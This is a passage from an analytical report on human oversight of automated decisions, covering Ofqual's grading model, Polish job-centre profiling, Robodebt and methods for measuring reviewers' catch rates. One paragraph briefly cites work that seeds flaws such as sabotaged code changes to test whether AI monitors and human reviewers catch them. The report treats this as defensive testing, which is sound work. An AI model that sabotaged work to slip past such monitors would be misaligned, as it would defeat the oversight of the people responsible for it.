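One adviser shared real authority over the model, although the case is often used as an example of advice without power. On 13 May, Ofqual's board supported delegating final decisions on the model's operation to an executive director and to Mike Cresswell, the chair of the advisory group, and asked to be informed of key decisions (Ofqual, 2020). The delegation did not extend to the group's other members, so an independent statistician among them could still see a problem and have no power to stop the model.

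The board also knew of an important gap in the evidence. According to Ofqual's minutes, members heard on 3 June that effects on individual schools and colleges would be hard to measure before the exam boards awarded grades. On 9 July they heard that national results would be 1% to 2% higher overall, and that some people wanted teachers' grades to count for more. Ofqual still held that standardisation was the fairest approach.

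Students would want to know how far their own grade might fall below their teachers' assessment and why, which a national average could not show. The claims tool raises the same problem, since its 91% accuracy does not help someone with irregular earnings whose claim is correct. Ofqual recorded that by 4 August the board had agreed not to intervene before results came out. A new technical panel would meet daily afterwards to deal with appeals, so the main safeguard for individual students would come after they had received their grades.

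Noden, Rutherford and colleagues report in *Grading gaps in summer 2020* that the grades failed to command public confidence and that Ofqual told exam boards to reissue them, using the teacher's grade wherever it was higher. Members of a House of Commons committee later questioned Ofqual about its relationship with the Department for Education. They asked about the ministerial direction and about rules for using mock exam grades in appeals, which Ofqual had published on 15 August and then withdrawn.

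More openness beforehand would have carried some risk. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, had supported the decision not to publish the models before results day because it was concerned that publication could influence teachers' grades or lead other organisations to produce conflicting estimates. It later examined all four UK nations' approaches in its review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*. Its main conclusion, as quoted in FE Week's *Watchdog fears public bodies will avoid statistical models following exam grading backlash*, was that transparency, communication and public acceptability mattered just as much as a model's technical design.

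A clearer paper might not have changed the outcome. Ministers had already ruled out exams, time was short, and every alternative would have been unfair to somebody. But Ofqual could have given its advisers more influence without letting them make the final decision. It could have asked the whole group for written advice on the likely effects on individual students and required the board to publish a reply before releasing any grades. If the advisers had warned that nobody could measure those effects in time, the board would have had to explain why it was going ahead anyway.

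## Time, authority and staff in actual deployments

Most members of Ofqual's advisory group could point out a problem with the grading model but had no power to stop it. Reviewers of individual cases can also lack the power to act, or have it but lack the time or knowledge to use it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines the four conditions for effective oversight that the EDPS adopted. It treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. A person can reliably prevent a harm only if some available action would prevent it, she knows what to do and when, she is in a fit state to do it, and she wants to.

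| Condition | What it means | In the benefits agency | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means to intervene | She can change the output or its effects | Her override changes the payment | A button that does nothing, or that works only for a moment |
| Access to relevant information | She knows enough about the system, the case and her options | She sees the payslips and knows what the payroll feed leaves out | Time pressure, poor training |
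| Freedom to decide | She can choose any available action and carry it out | She is alert, and can override without fear | Exhaustion, very dull work |
| Intentions that fit the role | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected | She tries to get the claim right | Conflicting duties, low motivation |

Sterz and colleagues call the third condition "self-control" and apply it mainly to the reviewer's state. A reviewer who has not slept, or whose work is so uneventful that her mind wanders, does not meet it. The EDPS reads the condition more broadly and asks whether she can override the system without fearing her employer's reaction.

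The two readings differ when a manager forbids overrides. If the caseworker is alert and the override button works, she arguably still meets the first three conditions on the narrow reading, because Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one. The wider reading suits workplaces better, since few employees will regularly risk their jobs over a stranger's claim.

### Poland's job centres

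Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The algorithm calculated a score from 24 pieces of data. Some, such as age, gender and disability, came from registration, and the rest came from an interview that a clerk conducted at a computer.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article from a non-profit group that studies automated decisions, describes three profiles of unemployed people. The first was for people likely to find work quickly. The second received most of the resources. The third was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from a German research institute, reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second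 and 33% in the third.

The algorithm was originally an advisory tool, and the software let clerks accept or refuse each result. According to early statistics that AlgorithmWatch cites, they changed just under 1 in 100. Agreement with the results is unlikely to explain why clerks accepted the rest. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed, though these were the views of offices, not individual clerks.

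AlgorithmWatch gives two reasons for the low override rate. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail, and they feared repercussions if a supervisor later questioned a decision. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

A simple calculation shows how strongly this fear can affect decisions. Let *q* be the clerk's estimate of the chance that a result is wrong. Let *A* be the trouble she expects if she accepts a wrong result, *B* the trouble if she overrides a correct one, and *w* the extra work of an override. She has a personal reason to override only when

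*q* > (*B* + *w*)/(*A* + *B*).

If accepting a wrong result and overriding a right one bring a clerk equal trouble, and an override takes no extra work, a clerk acting in her own interest should override whenever she thinks the result is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings nine times as much trouble, she has to be more than 90% sure the result is wrong. If the extra work is a greater burden to her than the trouble from accepting a wrong result, she has no personal reason to override even when she is certain. Clerks who care about the person in front of them will override more often, but the office has made it burdensome for them to do so.

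None of the four conditions was fully met for the Polish clerks. They had a means to intervene, but some managers barred them from using it. They lacked information because, according to the EDPS, they had too little training and the system's presentation made its results hard to assess. Workload and fear limited their freedom to decide. Their intentions were also in conflict, because the ministry wanted them to have the final say but also wanted more standardised decisions.

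Clerks responded to these pressures differently. HIIG reports that many treated the computer as the decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. Since clerks rarely changed the final result, they probably made some of these adjustments earlier, in the answers they entered. The override rate may therefore understate clerks' influence, and it does not capture whether a clerk quietly steered someone away from the third profile or towards it.

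The interview could also introduce errors. Clerks had to choose one of 22 fixed answers to record what a person described as their main obstacle to finding work. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised clerks to hide the questionnaire and its answer options from the unemployed to prevent abuse. People who did not see the options could not point out a clerk's wrong choice.

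*How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, groups the influences on frontline oversight into four types: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. On this view, training clerks to resist automation bias would have dealt with only part of the problem, because they would still have had the same queue and supervisors.

Institutions outside the job centres ended the scheme. Poland's audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, partly because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that the law itself should have specified what data the tool could use. The government then moved to abolish the scheme by December 2019.

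Staff in Poland's employment service were still short of time after the algorithm was removed. The OECD reports that the number of specialised staff has fallen, especially those who work directly with clients. The number of managers has remained stable, and staff report more administrative work.

### Robodebt and volume targets

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax office income data with the income that benefit recipients had reported, and often issued a debt notice when the two differed. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check, under policies and targets that prioritized the number of notices over accuracy.

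The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions. In its view, employees had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system but were working to meet performance goals rather than to protect claimants from harm. This explanation describes the result well but could suggest that more conscientious employees would have solved the problem.

Suppose a target allows 12 minutes for each notice, but a proper check takes 30. An employee who carries out every check will fall 60% short of the target. She may want to check every notice properly, but she cannot do so and meet the target, and only a manager can change the target. These figures are invented, but any target set without regard to how long a check takes can have the same effect.

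The number of notices that employees looked at also matters. The EDPS writes that notices often went out without adequate human oversight and that employees processed them without proper review. Lower targets might have helped if employees opened files and approved them in seconds. But if nobody opened a file, no reviewer's intentions could be at fault, and the agency first had to put a person in the process. Counting the notices that employees opened, and those they changed or withdrew, would distinguish the two failures.

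### Language models in Canadian child welfare

AI can also help reviewers get access to information, the condition that time pressure damages most. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that suspected its caseworkers were staying involved with some families for too long. Long involvement stresses families and takes caseworkers away from other families who need them.

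When a family needs continuing support, the caseworker draws up a service plan with them. In a paraphrased example, the objective is for a child to grow up with parents who handle conflict well, and one activity is for a family member to learn to control his anger. Evidence of the family's later progress is spread through the agency's case notes. Moon and colleagues used language models to find the notes related to the plan's goals and identify themes in those notes. They chose models that could run locally because the records were sensitive.

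The models could signal that a case was progressing or departing from its plan, which could help a caseworker notice a gap in her work. But they missed developments that only someone with social work training would recognise, and these were the ones practitioners wanted help with. For example, it is easy to match a note that a father attended every session of a course to a goal, but harder to tell whether the children are still afraid of him, which may not be recorded in any note.

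This study used existing records, so it shows what the models could find but not how caseworkers would use them under pressure. An agency could use the output to spare caseworkers hours of reading and give them more time with families. It could instead treat "goals met" as a reason to close a case and start counting closures, which would recreate Robodebt's conflict between volume and accuracy.

Moon and colleagues also cite studies in which child welfare workers knew the limits of their prediction tools and, unlike most Polish clerks, overrode wrong recommendations or changed the data going into the tools. Professional training may explain part of the difference, but their managers may also have given them more freedom. Moon and colleagues note that even accurate predictions often don't lead to better services, because good foster homes and housing are scarce.

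### A shortage of reviewers in the US government

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington on 21 October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back to people.

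Rojas would give AI agents a minimal role and minimal privileges. He would let them run without a person only where an agency had good risk management, had analysed its networks and had a "demilitarised zone", a separate part of the network that shields internal systems. The department would then monitor the networks and tools continuously. In effect, he proposed moving people from in the loop to on the loop and replacing some of their review with technical barriers.

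Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view and supported keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, in that the person who hands it over is still responsible for the consequences.

The two officials were answering different questions. Phogat's point about responsibility holds even if Rojas is right about staffing, because an agency that can't review its agents' work is still responsible for it. Being responsible doesn't give the agency the reviewers it needs, but it can review fewer cases properly, restrict what the system does, or keep the system out of decisions that need a reviewer. Rojas's claim is strongest as an argument against requiring a person to approve everything.

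His safeguards also suit some work better than others. Minimal privileges can stop an agent from reaching a database it doesn't need, and network monitoring can reveal an attempt to do so. Neither would reveal that an agent had mistaken back pay for regular income, because the agent would be reading the right file with the access it had been given. Monitoring also needs staff to read the reports and act on them. These were one official's remarks at a conference, and they concerned IT more than casework, but other agencies that have lost staff will face the same pressure.

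### Interviews with 18 practitioners

Companies report a related problem: AI output grows faster than their capacity to check it. In March and April 2026, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners, including software architects, engineering leads and digital managers, for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. They worked in telecommunications, defence, cars, energy, banking, aviation, government and business software. The interviews covered generative AI in software engineering, where a reviewer checks code or a design, so they are only indirect evidence about human review of loan or benefit decisions.

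Nearly all the interviewees described a human in the loop as the current default, and one bank's policy requires it for every AI system. But several interviewees, especially those in business software, said the amount people have to check is growing faster than they can manage.

At a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines, AI now generates 22% of production code. An interviewee there described the difficulty with AI output as "8 out of 10 correct". Correcting the two bad outputs may be quick once they are found, but a reviewer who doesn't know which two are wrong has to check all ten. AI therefore saves the reviewer much less time than its success rate suggests.

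The interviewees also worried about who would do the checking in future. One said that AI makes senior engineers much more productive but junior ones less effective, because the juniors don't understand the system well enough to check the output. If companies then give juniors less work, they will have fewer experienced reviewers in ten years. The interviewee from the bank had seen employees hand over their thinking to AI and lose the ability to criticise its answers. Few organisations had a plan for this, although one government body was creating "AI trainer" roles.

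Many interviewees expected people to move from approving outputs to monitoring the system, and the main reason they gave was growing confidence in it. A consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry wanted people in the loop at the start and thought companies could "incrementally release the human" as a system proved reliable. An automotive architect expected AI to take over routine checks so that people could spend more time deciding what the product should be. National law prevented this change for lethal decisions in defence, though the defence interviewee thought the law would change quickly in a war.

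This is a better reason than a lack of staff, but the two can look the same from outside because in both cases the company stops approving individual outputs. Telling them apart would require seeing the test results that justified the change and checking that they covered the work the system now does. The consultant described a case in which engineers extended an underwater vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle, and an automatic fail-safe stopped it.

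Bosch and colleagues propose that an organisation is in trouble when the AI's authority exceeds the organisation's means of testing, containing and overseeing it. Their example is a national digital service where about 94% of development staff use generative AI daily while managers are still writing the policies. The service partly compensates by never giving the model real personal data. Controls that are too strict for the AI's authority waste effort, as when the bank applies strict controls to AI that only makes suggestions. The interviewee there accepted the extra effort in return for lower risk.

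This hypothesis fits the interviews, but nobody has tested it against outcomes. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and deliberately chose senior people, who may know more about a company's plans than about how carefully employees read outputs when they are tired and have already read dozens that day. They also used language models to help summarise the interviews, although they checked the summaries and took quotations from the transcripts.

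### Where review changed the decision

HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) describes a bank process in Germany that divides the reviewer's job between two groups of employees. A credit agency's score goes into the bank's own model, which shows a green light for approval, red for refusal, or yellow for review by a risk analyst, who makes the final decision. These systems mostly follow fixed rules, and adaptive AI is not yet common in credit checks.

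The front-desk employee meets the applicant, explains the process and can see the score, but has no authority over a clear result. The analyst has authority in yellow cases and often has years of experience, but has less contact with the applicant and less of the relevant information.

René Stephan, an adviser who took part in the research, described parents on parental leave who wanted a mortgage. He would not have thought the bank could offer them one, but a caseworker found their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually. A temporary fall in income can make a family look like a poor credit risk, and back pay can similarly make a claimant appear to earn too much.

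Review worked here in the sense that a person noticed what the standard process would have missed and had a way to act on it. All four conditions were present. The bank allowed manual processing, the adviser knew about the parental leave, the caseworker was free to depart from the standard result, and both wanted to find a fair answer. But this is one employee's recollection, and it does not show whether the family kept up the payments or how many similar families were refused. The outcome also depended on the adviser asking. A less curious colleague might have accepted the standard result, and an applicant who used only an online form might have had no adviser.

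The large hospital study of lung scans gives stronger evidence, because experts checked the cases where radiologists and the tool disagreed and usually sided with the radiologists. Unlike many of the Polish clerks, the radiologists could disagree with the tool as an ordinary part of their job.

The German banks still had weaknesses that could undermine this kind of review. HIIG found that nobody had a complete overview of the automated process. Some employees did not know whether their system used fixed rules or AI, or what its limits were. Without that knowledge, they may misjudge which results to question. HIIG recommends regular technical training for front-desk staff and risk analysts, and clearer communication within banks about how the system reaches its decisions.

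### Obstacles in both sectors

Lack of time is the most common obstacle in these cases, but understaffing is not always the cause. An organisation can hire more reviewers and still set a target that rules out careful checks, or fail to give them clear instructions. The EDPS describes a tool for predicting severe violence between partners that the Basque Country first developed for police officers and later gave to judges. Both groups reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores. When an organisation gives a tool to a new group of reviewers, it has to reconsider what they know and what they are supposed to do with the output.

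Boredom can do as much damage as overwork. Faas and colleagues connect the four conditions to job design and argue that people are more likely to have the right intentions if their work is satisfying and lets them make a meaningful contribution. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers in badly designed jobs may stop trying or override outputs just to feel needed. A manager who responds to a low override rate by demanding more overrides could therefore get more mistakes.

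Public agencies face some obstacles that companies don't. A bank with too few analysts can accept fewer applications, but a job centre can't turn away unemployed people when it is busy. Outside bodies also set its budget and much of its procedure. In Poland, the ministry set one process for almost 350 local offices, and local managers decided how much freedom clerks would have. A person who disagrees with the result usually has no other benefits agency to try.

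Outsiders had more ways to challenge the Polish system than they would normally have with a company. Campaigners used freedom of information law and a court case to obtain the interview questions and scoring rules, and auditors and the human rights commissioner could also investigate. This took years, and in the meantime unemployed people had no right to contest a profile or ask for human intervention.

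Companies more often divide the work between organisations. A lender that uses a credit agency's score may not know how the agency calculated it, as in the SCHUFA case. Large technology companies often have subcontractors review harmful posts. According to the EDPS, these reviewers may have only seconds to judge violent or abusive material, often without mental health support. The technology company sets the pace and the subcontractor employs the reviewers, so each can hold the other responsible for the working conditions.

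Suppliers can also rely on reviewers they don't employ. According to the EDPS, the providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, assumed doctors would catch its errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. A hospital that buys such a system should ask the supplier how long a proper check took in testing and compare that with the length of its appointments.

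Commercial goals can also make a reviewer less likely to object. A lender that refuses a good borrower loses the profit on one loan, while the borrower may lose a home. Employees rewarded only for avoiding defaults will seldom look for wrongful refusals. The EDPS warns that a system and its reviewer may agree on an unfair result, such as an excessive price for a loan, because both serve the company's interests. The hiring and lending professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre were similarly reluctant to challenge their employers' guidelines.

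### Who takes the blame

In Sterz and colleagues' account, a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if she meets the first three of the four conditions, which are the power to affect the harm, enough knowledge of the situation, and control over her own actions. An employer that withholds any of these therefore cannot fairly place the moral blame for a missed error on the reviewer. Several people, including the deployer, can be responsible for the same harm. Sterz and colleagues warn against using this account as a guide to legal responsibility, which differs between countries and areas of law.

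Under this account, a Polish clerk who could not have known that a profile was wrong would bear little responsibility. A clerk who knew it was wrong but had orders not to change it may bear some, because she could have disobeyed, but the manager who gave the order bears more. In Robodebt, an employee who had time to check but chose not to is more responsible than one whose target made checking impossible.

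*Don't blame me* (2026) examined how responsible people feel in this position, using an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less about the situation and had less to do with the crash than those who had one. Their feelings matched the moral account quite well. But managers, courts and journalists may judge a reviewer differently, and her name is on the record whether or not she had a choice. Feeling uninvolved may also be harmful, because a reviewer who thinks her decisions make no difference has less reason to examine the next case.

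Both the human overseer and the organisation can contribute to an accident. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. According to the EDPS, US accident investigators found that her distraction had impaired her ability to act in time, and that Uber's design had not done enough to ensure she was overseeing the car. She could have watched the road, but the company had given her a monotonous job in which attention is known to drift, without an adequate way to detect when it did, and blaming only her would not fix that job for the next driver.

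Sterz and colleagues expect reviewers to be more attentive if they have to explain their decisions, but a record of reasons alone can't show whether a reviewer had any real control. A fairer record would also include her working conditions, such as how many cases she had that day, how long she had for each, what information she could see and whether her manager had restricted overrides. An investigator could then tell whether she neglected a check or was never able to make it.

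## Checking whether the review works

A record of working conditions can show that a caseworker had the time and authority to catch a mistake, but not how many mistakes she caught. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it proves little on its own. Three caseworkers who each override 20 of 1,000 recommendations all have an override rate of 2%, but they may have caught different numbers of mistakes.

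| | Machine's errors before review | Overrides that were right | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker A | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Caseworker B | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Caseworker C, who picks claims at random | 20 | 0 or 1 | About 39 |

All three have an override rate of 2%. A catches every error of a system that is wrong 2% of the time, while B catches only a fifth of the errors of a system that is wrong 10% of the time. An auditor who rechecked the overrides would soon find C but could not tell A from B, because all their overrides were right. The difference is in the claims they approved, where B missed errors and A did not.

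### Planting errors

An agency can measure the share of errors that reviewers catch by giving them some errors it already knows about. The ICO's *Human review*, audit advice from the UK data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, in which an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. In the benefits agency, such a test could run as follows:

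1. A test team lists the types of mistake that appear in successful appeals, such as back pay counted as regular income.
2. It copies closed claims whose correct result is certain, changes the personal details and gives each copy a wrong recommendation of one of these types.
3. It adds the copies to the ordinary queue. Caseworkers know that the agency runs such tests, but not which claims are planted.
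4. If a caseworker asks for payslips, the team replies as the claimant would.
5. The team records her decision and then tells her about the error.

Without the fourth step, the agency would test how well caseworkers read a file but not whether they look for what is missing from it. The team should also plant errors sparingly, because caseworkers who keep finding them will become more alert than usual. Twenty planted claims among 2,000 a month would be 1% of the work and produce 100 results in five months.

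Suppose the caseworkers catch 60 of the 100. The standard error of a share *p* measured on *n* cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 50% to 70%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives roughly 50% to 69%.

That range is wide enough to affect the agency's decision. If caseworkers also wrongly override 3% of correct recommendations, then by the earlier error formula, review helps only when the machine is wrong in more than 5.7% of claims if the true catch rate is at the bottom of the range, or 4.2% if it is at the top. For a machine that is wrong in 5% of claims, the test results don't show whether review helps. Planting 400 claims would narrow the range to about 55% to 65%, but at 20 a month this would take 20 months. An individual caseworker who caught 10 of 17 planted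 errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 36% to 78%, so a manager shouldn't rank staff on one round of testing.

The interval also covers only chance variation, so it doesn't account for planted errors that are easier or harder to spot than real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Without those seven, the best score would have been 76%. People may find omissions easier or harder to spot than these systems did, but a benefits agency that plants only wrong figures won't learn how caseworkers handle a missing payslip.

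Litvak did not measure false alarms, but the agency has to, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error.

Where the planted errors enter the process also matters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of seeded flaws, such as a sabotaged code change, that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. If the benefits agency plants errors directly in caseworkers' queues, the test leaves out errors that the confidence rule would never have sent there. If the rule sends half of the machine's errors to a caseworker and she catches 60% of those, the whole process catches only 30%. The paper also proposes timing each stage, from an AI agent's action to the monitor's flag, to human review, and to the repair. An error that a reviewer finds after the agency has paid is harder to correct.

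Agencies that guess what share of errors their reviewers will catch can make plans that don't work. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that an AI system flags. Checking only the flagged cases would bring 17 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors if reviewers corrected 60% of these errors, and 21 if they corrected all of them. Adding ordinary checks of other cases would raise these numbers to 24 and 27.

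Planted claims must not affect anyone's money, so the test team should never alter the recommendation on a live claim. Each planted claim needs a hidden mark that stops the agency's other systems from issuing a payment or a letter, and keeps the claim out of official statistics and the model's retraining data. Real claimants could still wait longer while caseworkers review planted claims. At 20 minutes each, 20 planted claims a month would take nearly seven hours, about 1% of the reviewers' time. The agency should add that time to their hours. Even a short delay in an emergency department could injure someone, so a hospital should test radiologists on old scans in a separate session, although the radiologists will then know they are being tested.

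### A second review without the AI's answer

Planted errors are artificial, so the agency should also look for real ones. It can draw a random sample of claims that caseworkers have already decided and have a second caseworker decide each one from the documents, without seeing the AI's recommendation, its confidence score or the first caseworker's decision. If the two caseworkers disagree, a third person settles the claim, after asking the claimant for more evidence if necessary.

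Suppose the agency does this for 400 claims and finds that the machine was right in 360. Caseworkers had overridden 11 of those, or 3%. The machine was wrong in the other 40, and caseworkers had caught 22 of those errors, or 55%. The 95% interval for that 55% runs from about 40% to 69%, wider than in the planted test because a random sample contains few errors. If the machine were wrong in only 2% of claims, a sample of 400 would contain about eight errors. At 20 minutes a claim, the second reviews alone take 133 hours, more than a month's work for one reviewer.

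Two caseworkers can also make the same mistake. If neither has the payslip, both may refuse the claim from the man with back pay, and the agency will count their agreement as a correct decision. The agency could reduce this risk by having the third person check some of the claims they agree on.

### Outcomes and trials

Later events, such as a loan default or a successful appeal, can reveal mistakes that nobody could have found in the file. But a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and appeals cover only people with the energy and knowledge to bring them. A benefits agency can find some of the missed mistakes by contacting a random sample of refused claimants and reopening their claims. It should also read complaints closely. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) summarises a talk by Motahhare Eslami on how ordinary users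 investigate and document harms that formal audits often miss.

A trial can show what the reviewer contributed, but outcomes alone can't, because nobody sees how the same cases would have ended without her. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) sets out a design that compares people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. Researchers randomly choose which cases come with an AI recommendation, and a person makes the final decision in every case.

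The random allocation largely solves the problem of not knowing how many refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose a lender has two groups of 1,000 applicants. Officers working alone approved 540 people who repaid and 60 who defaulted. Officers with AI approved 565 who repaid and 55 who defaulted. The two groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay. Officers with AI approved 25 more of them, so they must have wrongly refused about 25 fewer. They also approved five fewer people who defaulted.

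The lender can work out whom the AI alone would have approved without letting it decide any applications. The officers will have refused some of these people, so the lender can't observe whether they would have repaid and can only give a range for the AI's results. If the officers refused 40 of them, anywhere from none to all 40 might have defaulted. The trial can also go wrong if officers learn from the AI and use what they learned in the cases they decide alone. To avoid this, the lender could assign each officer, rather than each application, to work with or without the AI, though it would need many more officers.

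Ben-Michael applied the method to a trial of a tool that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. In this court, the tool's recommendations did not make a judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the tool or a language model would have made them less accurate. In *Man and machine*, a review of AI in courts, Dyevre (2026) finds that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A supplier's accuracy figures show only how well a tool predicts. Dyevre distinguishes this from two questions it is easily confused with, whether the tool predicts better than people and how it changes judges' decisions.

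Each test needs its own records:

| Test | What it measures | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Share of known errors caught | A protected list of planted cases and correct answers; each decision, its reason and the time taken |
| Second review | Errors caught, and correct outputs overturned | The file as it stood at the time; both decisions; the third person's reasons |
| Follow-up | How decisions turned out | A link from each decision to later appeals, repayments or diagnoses; the model version |
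| Trial | What the person and the AI each add | The group each case was in; the AI's output for every case, even where the reviewer did not see it; outcomes |

An agency can't recreate some of these records later. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, Thokozile Phiri asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI recommendation, what she saw on her screen and which version of the model made the recommendation. Royce Priem replies that the software has to record at the time what she saw and whether she could still intervene.

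### Three layers of oversight

An agency that runs all four tests still has to decide who acts on the results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and divides it into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops individual outputs. In systemic oversight, people look at results across many cases and change the model or how staff use it. In compliance oversight, people enforce the law and the organisation's contracts.

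One example is a system that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. It first turns speech into text, and it makes more mistakes when the sound is poor, particularly for applicants whose first language is not English. These mistakes can lower an applicant's score.

| Layer | Who does it in the hiring example | What they can detect that the others would miss | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
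| Real-time | Hiring manager | One applicant's answers garbled by a bad microphone | Ignore the score and assess the applicant herself |
| Systemic | Technician | Scores drifting down over months for one group of applicants | Warn the others; stop the system |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | A reported difference between groups that amounts to unfair treatment | Stop the system; propose a remedy |

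The hiring manager might see two or three applicants with strong accents in a month, too few to reveal a pattern. The technician sees the pattern in the averages, but he can't tell from an average that a particular candidate gave an excellent answer which the software misheard. Neither of them has the training to judge whether the difference between groups is unfair. The compliance officer does, but in this example she relies on the other two to report the difference and may never hear of it if they don't.

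The same person can work in more than one layer. A radiologist who corrects an AI report can also tell the hospital's clinical safety officer that the same error keeps appearing. Planted errors mainly test the real-time layer, while the systemic layer relies on outcomes and trials for evidence. The compliance officer can check that somebody ran the tests and acted on the results.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight and each might leave it to the other. This is useful to know before a system goes live, but they did the exercise only on paper, so it doesn't show that organisations using the template prevent more harm. They also acknowledge that it is hard to test whether oversight meets legal requirements,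 because nobody has turned those requirements into clear criteria.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

All of these checks could take place after an agency has adopted a system. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this is too late. He examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and found two flaws.

Policies on human oversight of algorithms assume that people can provide it. Some policies restrict decisions made without human involvement, some stress that officials are free to depart from the algorithm, and others require officials' involvement to be meaningful. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight that any of these policies expects. He also considers the number of overrides misleading as evidence of good oversight.

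The second flaw follows from the first. A policy that promises human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, because the reviewer appears to deal with the objections. The faults remain, and when the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who had the final say. On this argument, ineffective review is worse than no review, because without it the agency might have had to fix the algorithm or give it up.

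Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. This evidence would include experiments with people using the algorithm before the agency adopts it, and monitoring afterwards. Second, the public would be able to examine the justification, and the agency couldn't adopt the algorithm without democratic approval. The agency would bear the burden of proof, so a lack of evidence would count against the algorithm, and critics wouldn't have to prove that it causes harm.

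His first claim is too broad for some kinds of work. Radiologists in the large hospital study corrected more errors than they added, and the judge in the bail trial did better than the algorithms. But the proposal still makes sense if only some reviewers fail and an agency can't tell in advance whether its own will. The wide variation between experiments supports this.

A more serious objection is that the proposal could protect bad existing practice. If an agency's caseworkers are wrong in 15% of claims today and would be wrong in 10% with an algorithm, every month spent gathering proof leaves more claimants with wrong decisions. The agency should therefore have to show that the new process is better than the present one, not that its reviewers catch nearly every error. Laboratory results may also fail to predict what tired staff do in an office, so monitoring the process after approval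 is as important as the approval itself.

Requiring public approval for every system could overwhelm the people who have to give it. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites a US government inventory of 3,611 uses of AI, of which 445 are high-impact. Full review is much more realistic for those 445. To add an incentive, Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI systems against set standards, and that agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. One evaluation could serve many decisions, which would keep the cost down.

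Green's proposal is for governments, but he has similar doubts about companies. He used Gmail's spam protection as an example and noted that overseers have many cases and little time (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). A company has no electorate to approve its systems, so a regulator or independent validators would have to examine the evidence instead.

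### Reasons to keep review that doesn't raise accuracy

Green himself sets out the case for official discretion, individual justice and due process. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists human agency and accountability among the aims of oversight, alongside reducing risk. On this view, an agency could have good reason to keep its caseworkers even if the machine made slightly fewer mistakes without them.

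One reason is that people should be able to put their case to someone before the state takes something from them. A claimant who loses after a fair hearing has at least had the chance to answer the evidence. Another is that rules can't anticipate every situation, and an official with discretion can respond to hardship that the rules overlook. Someone must also be answerable for the result. Caputo distinguishes between understanding the reasons for a decision and knowing which official or institution is responsible for it, and considers both necessary for holding government to account.

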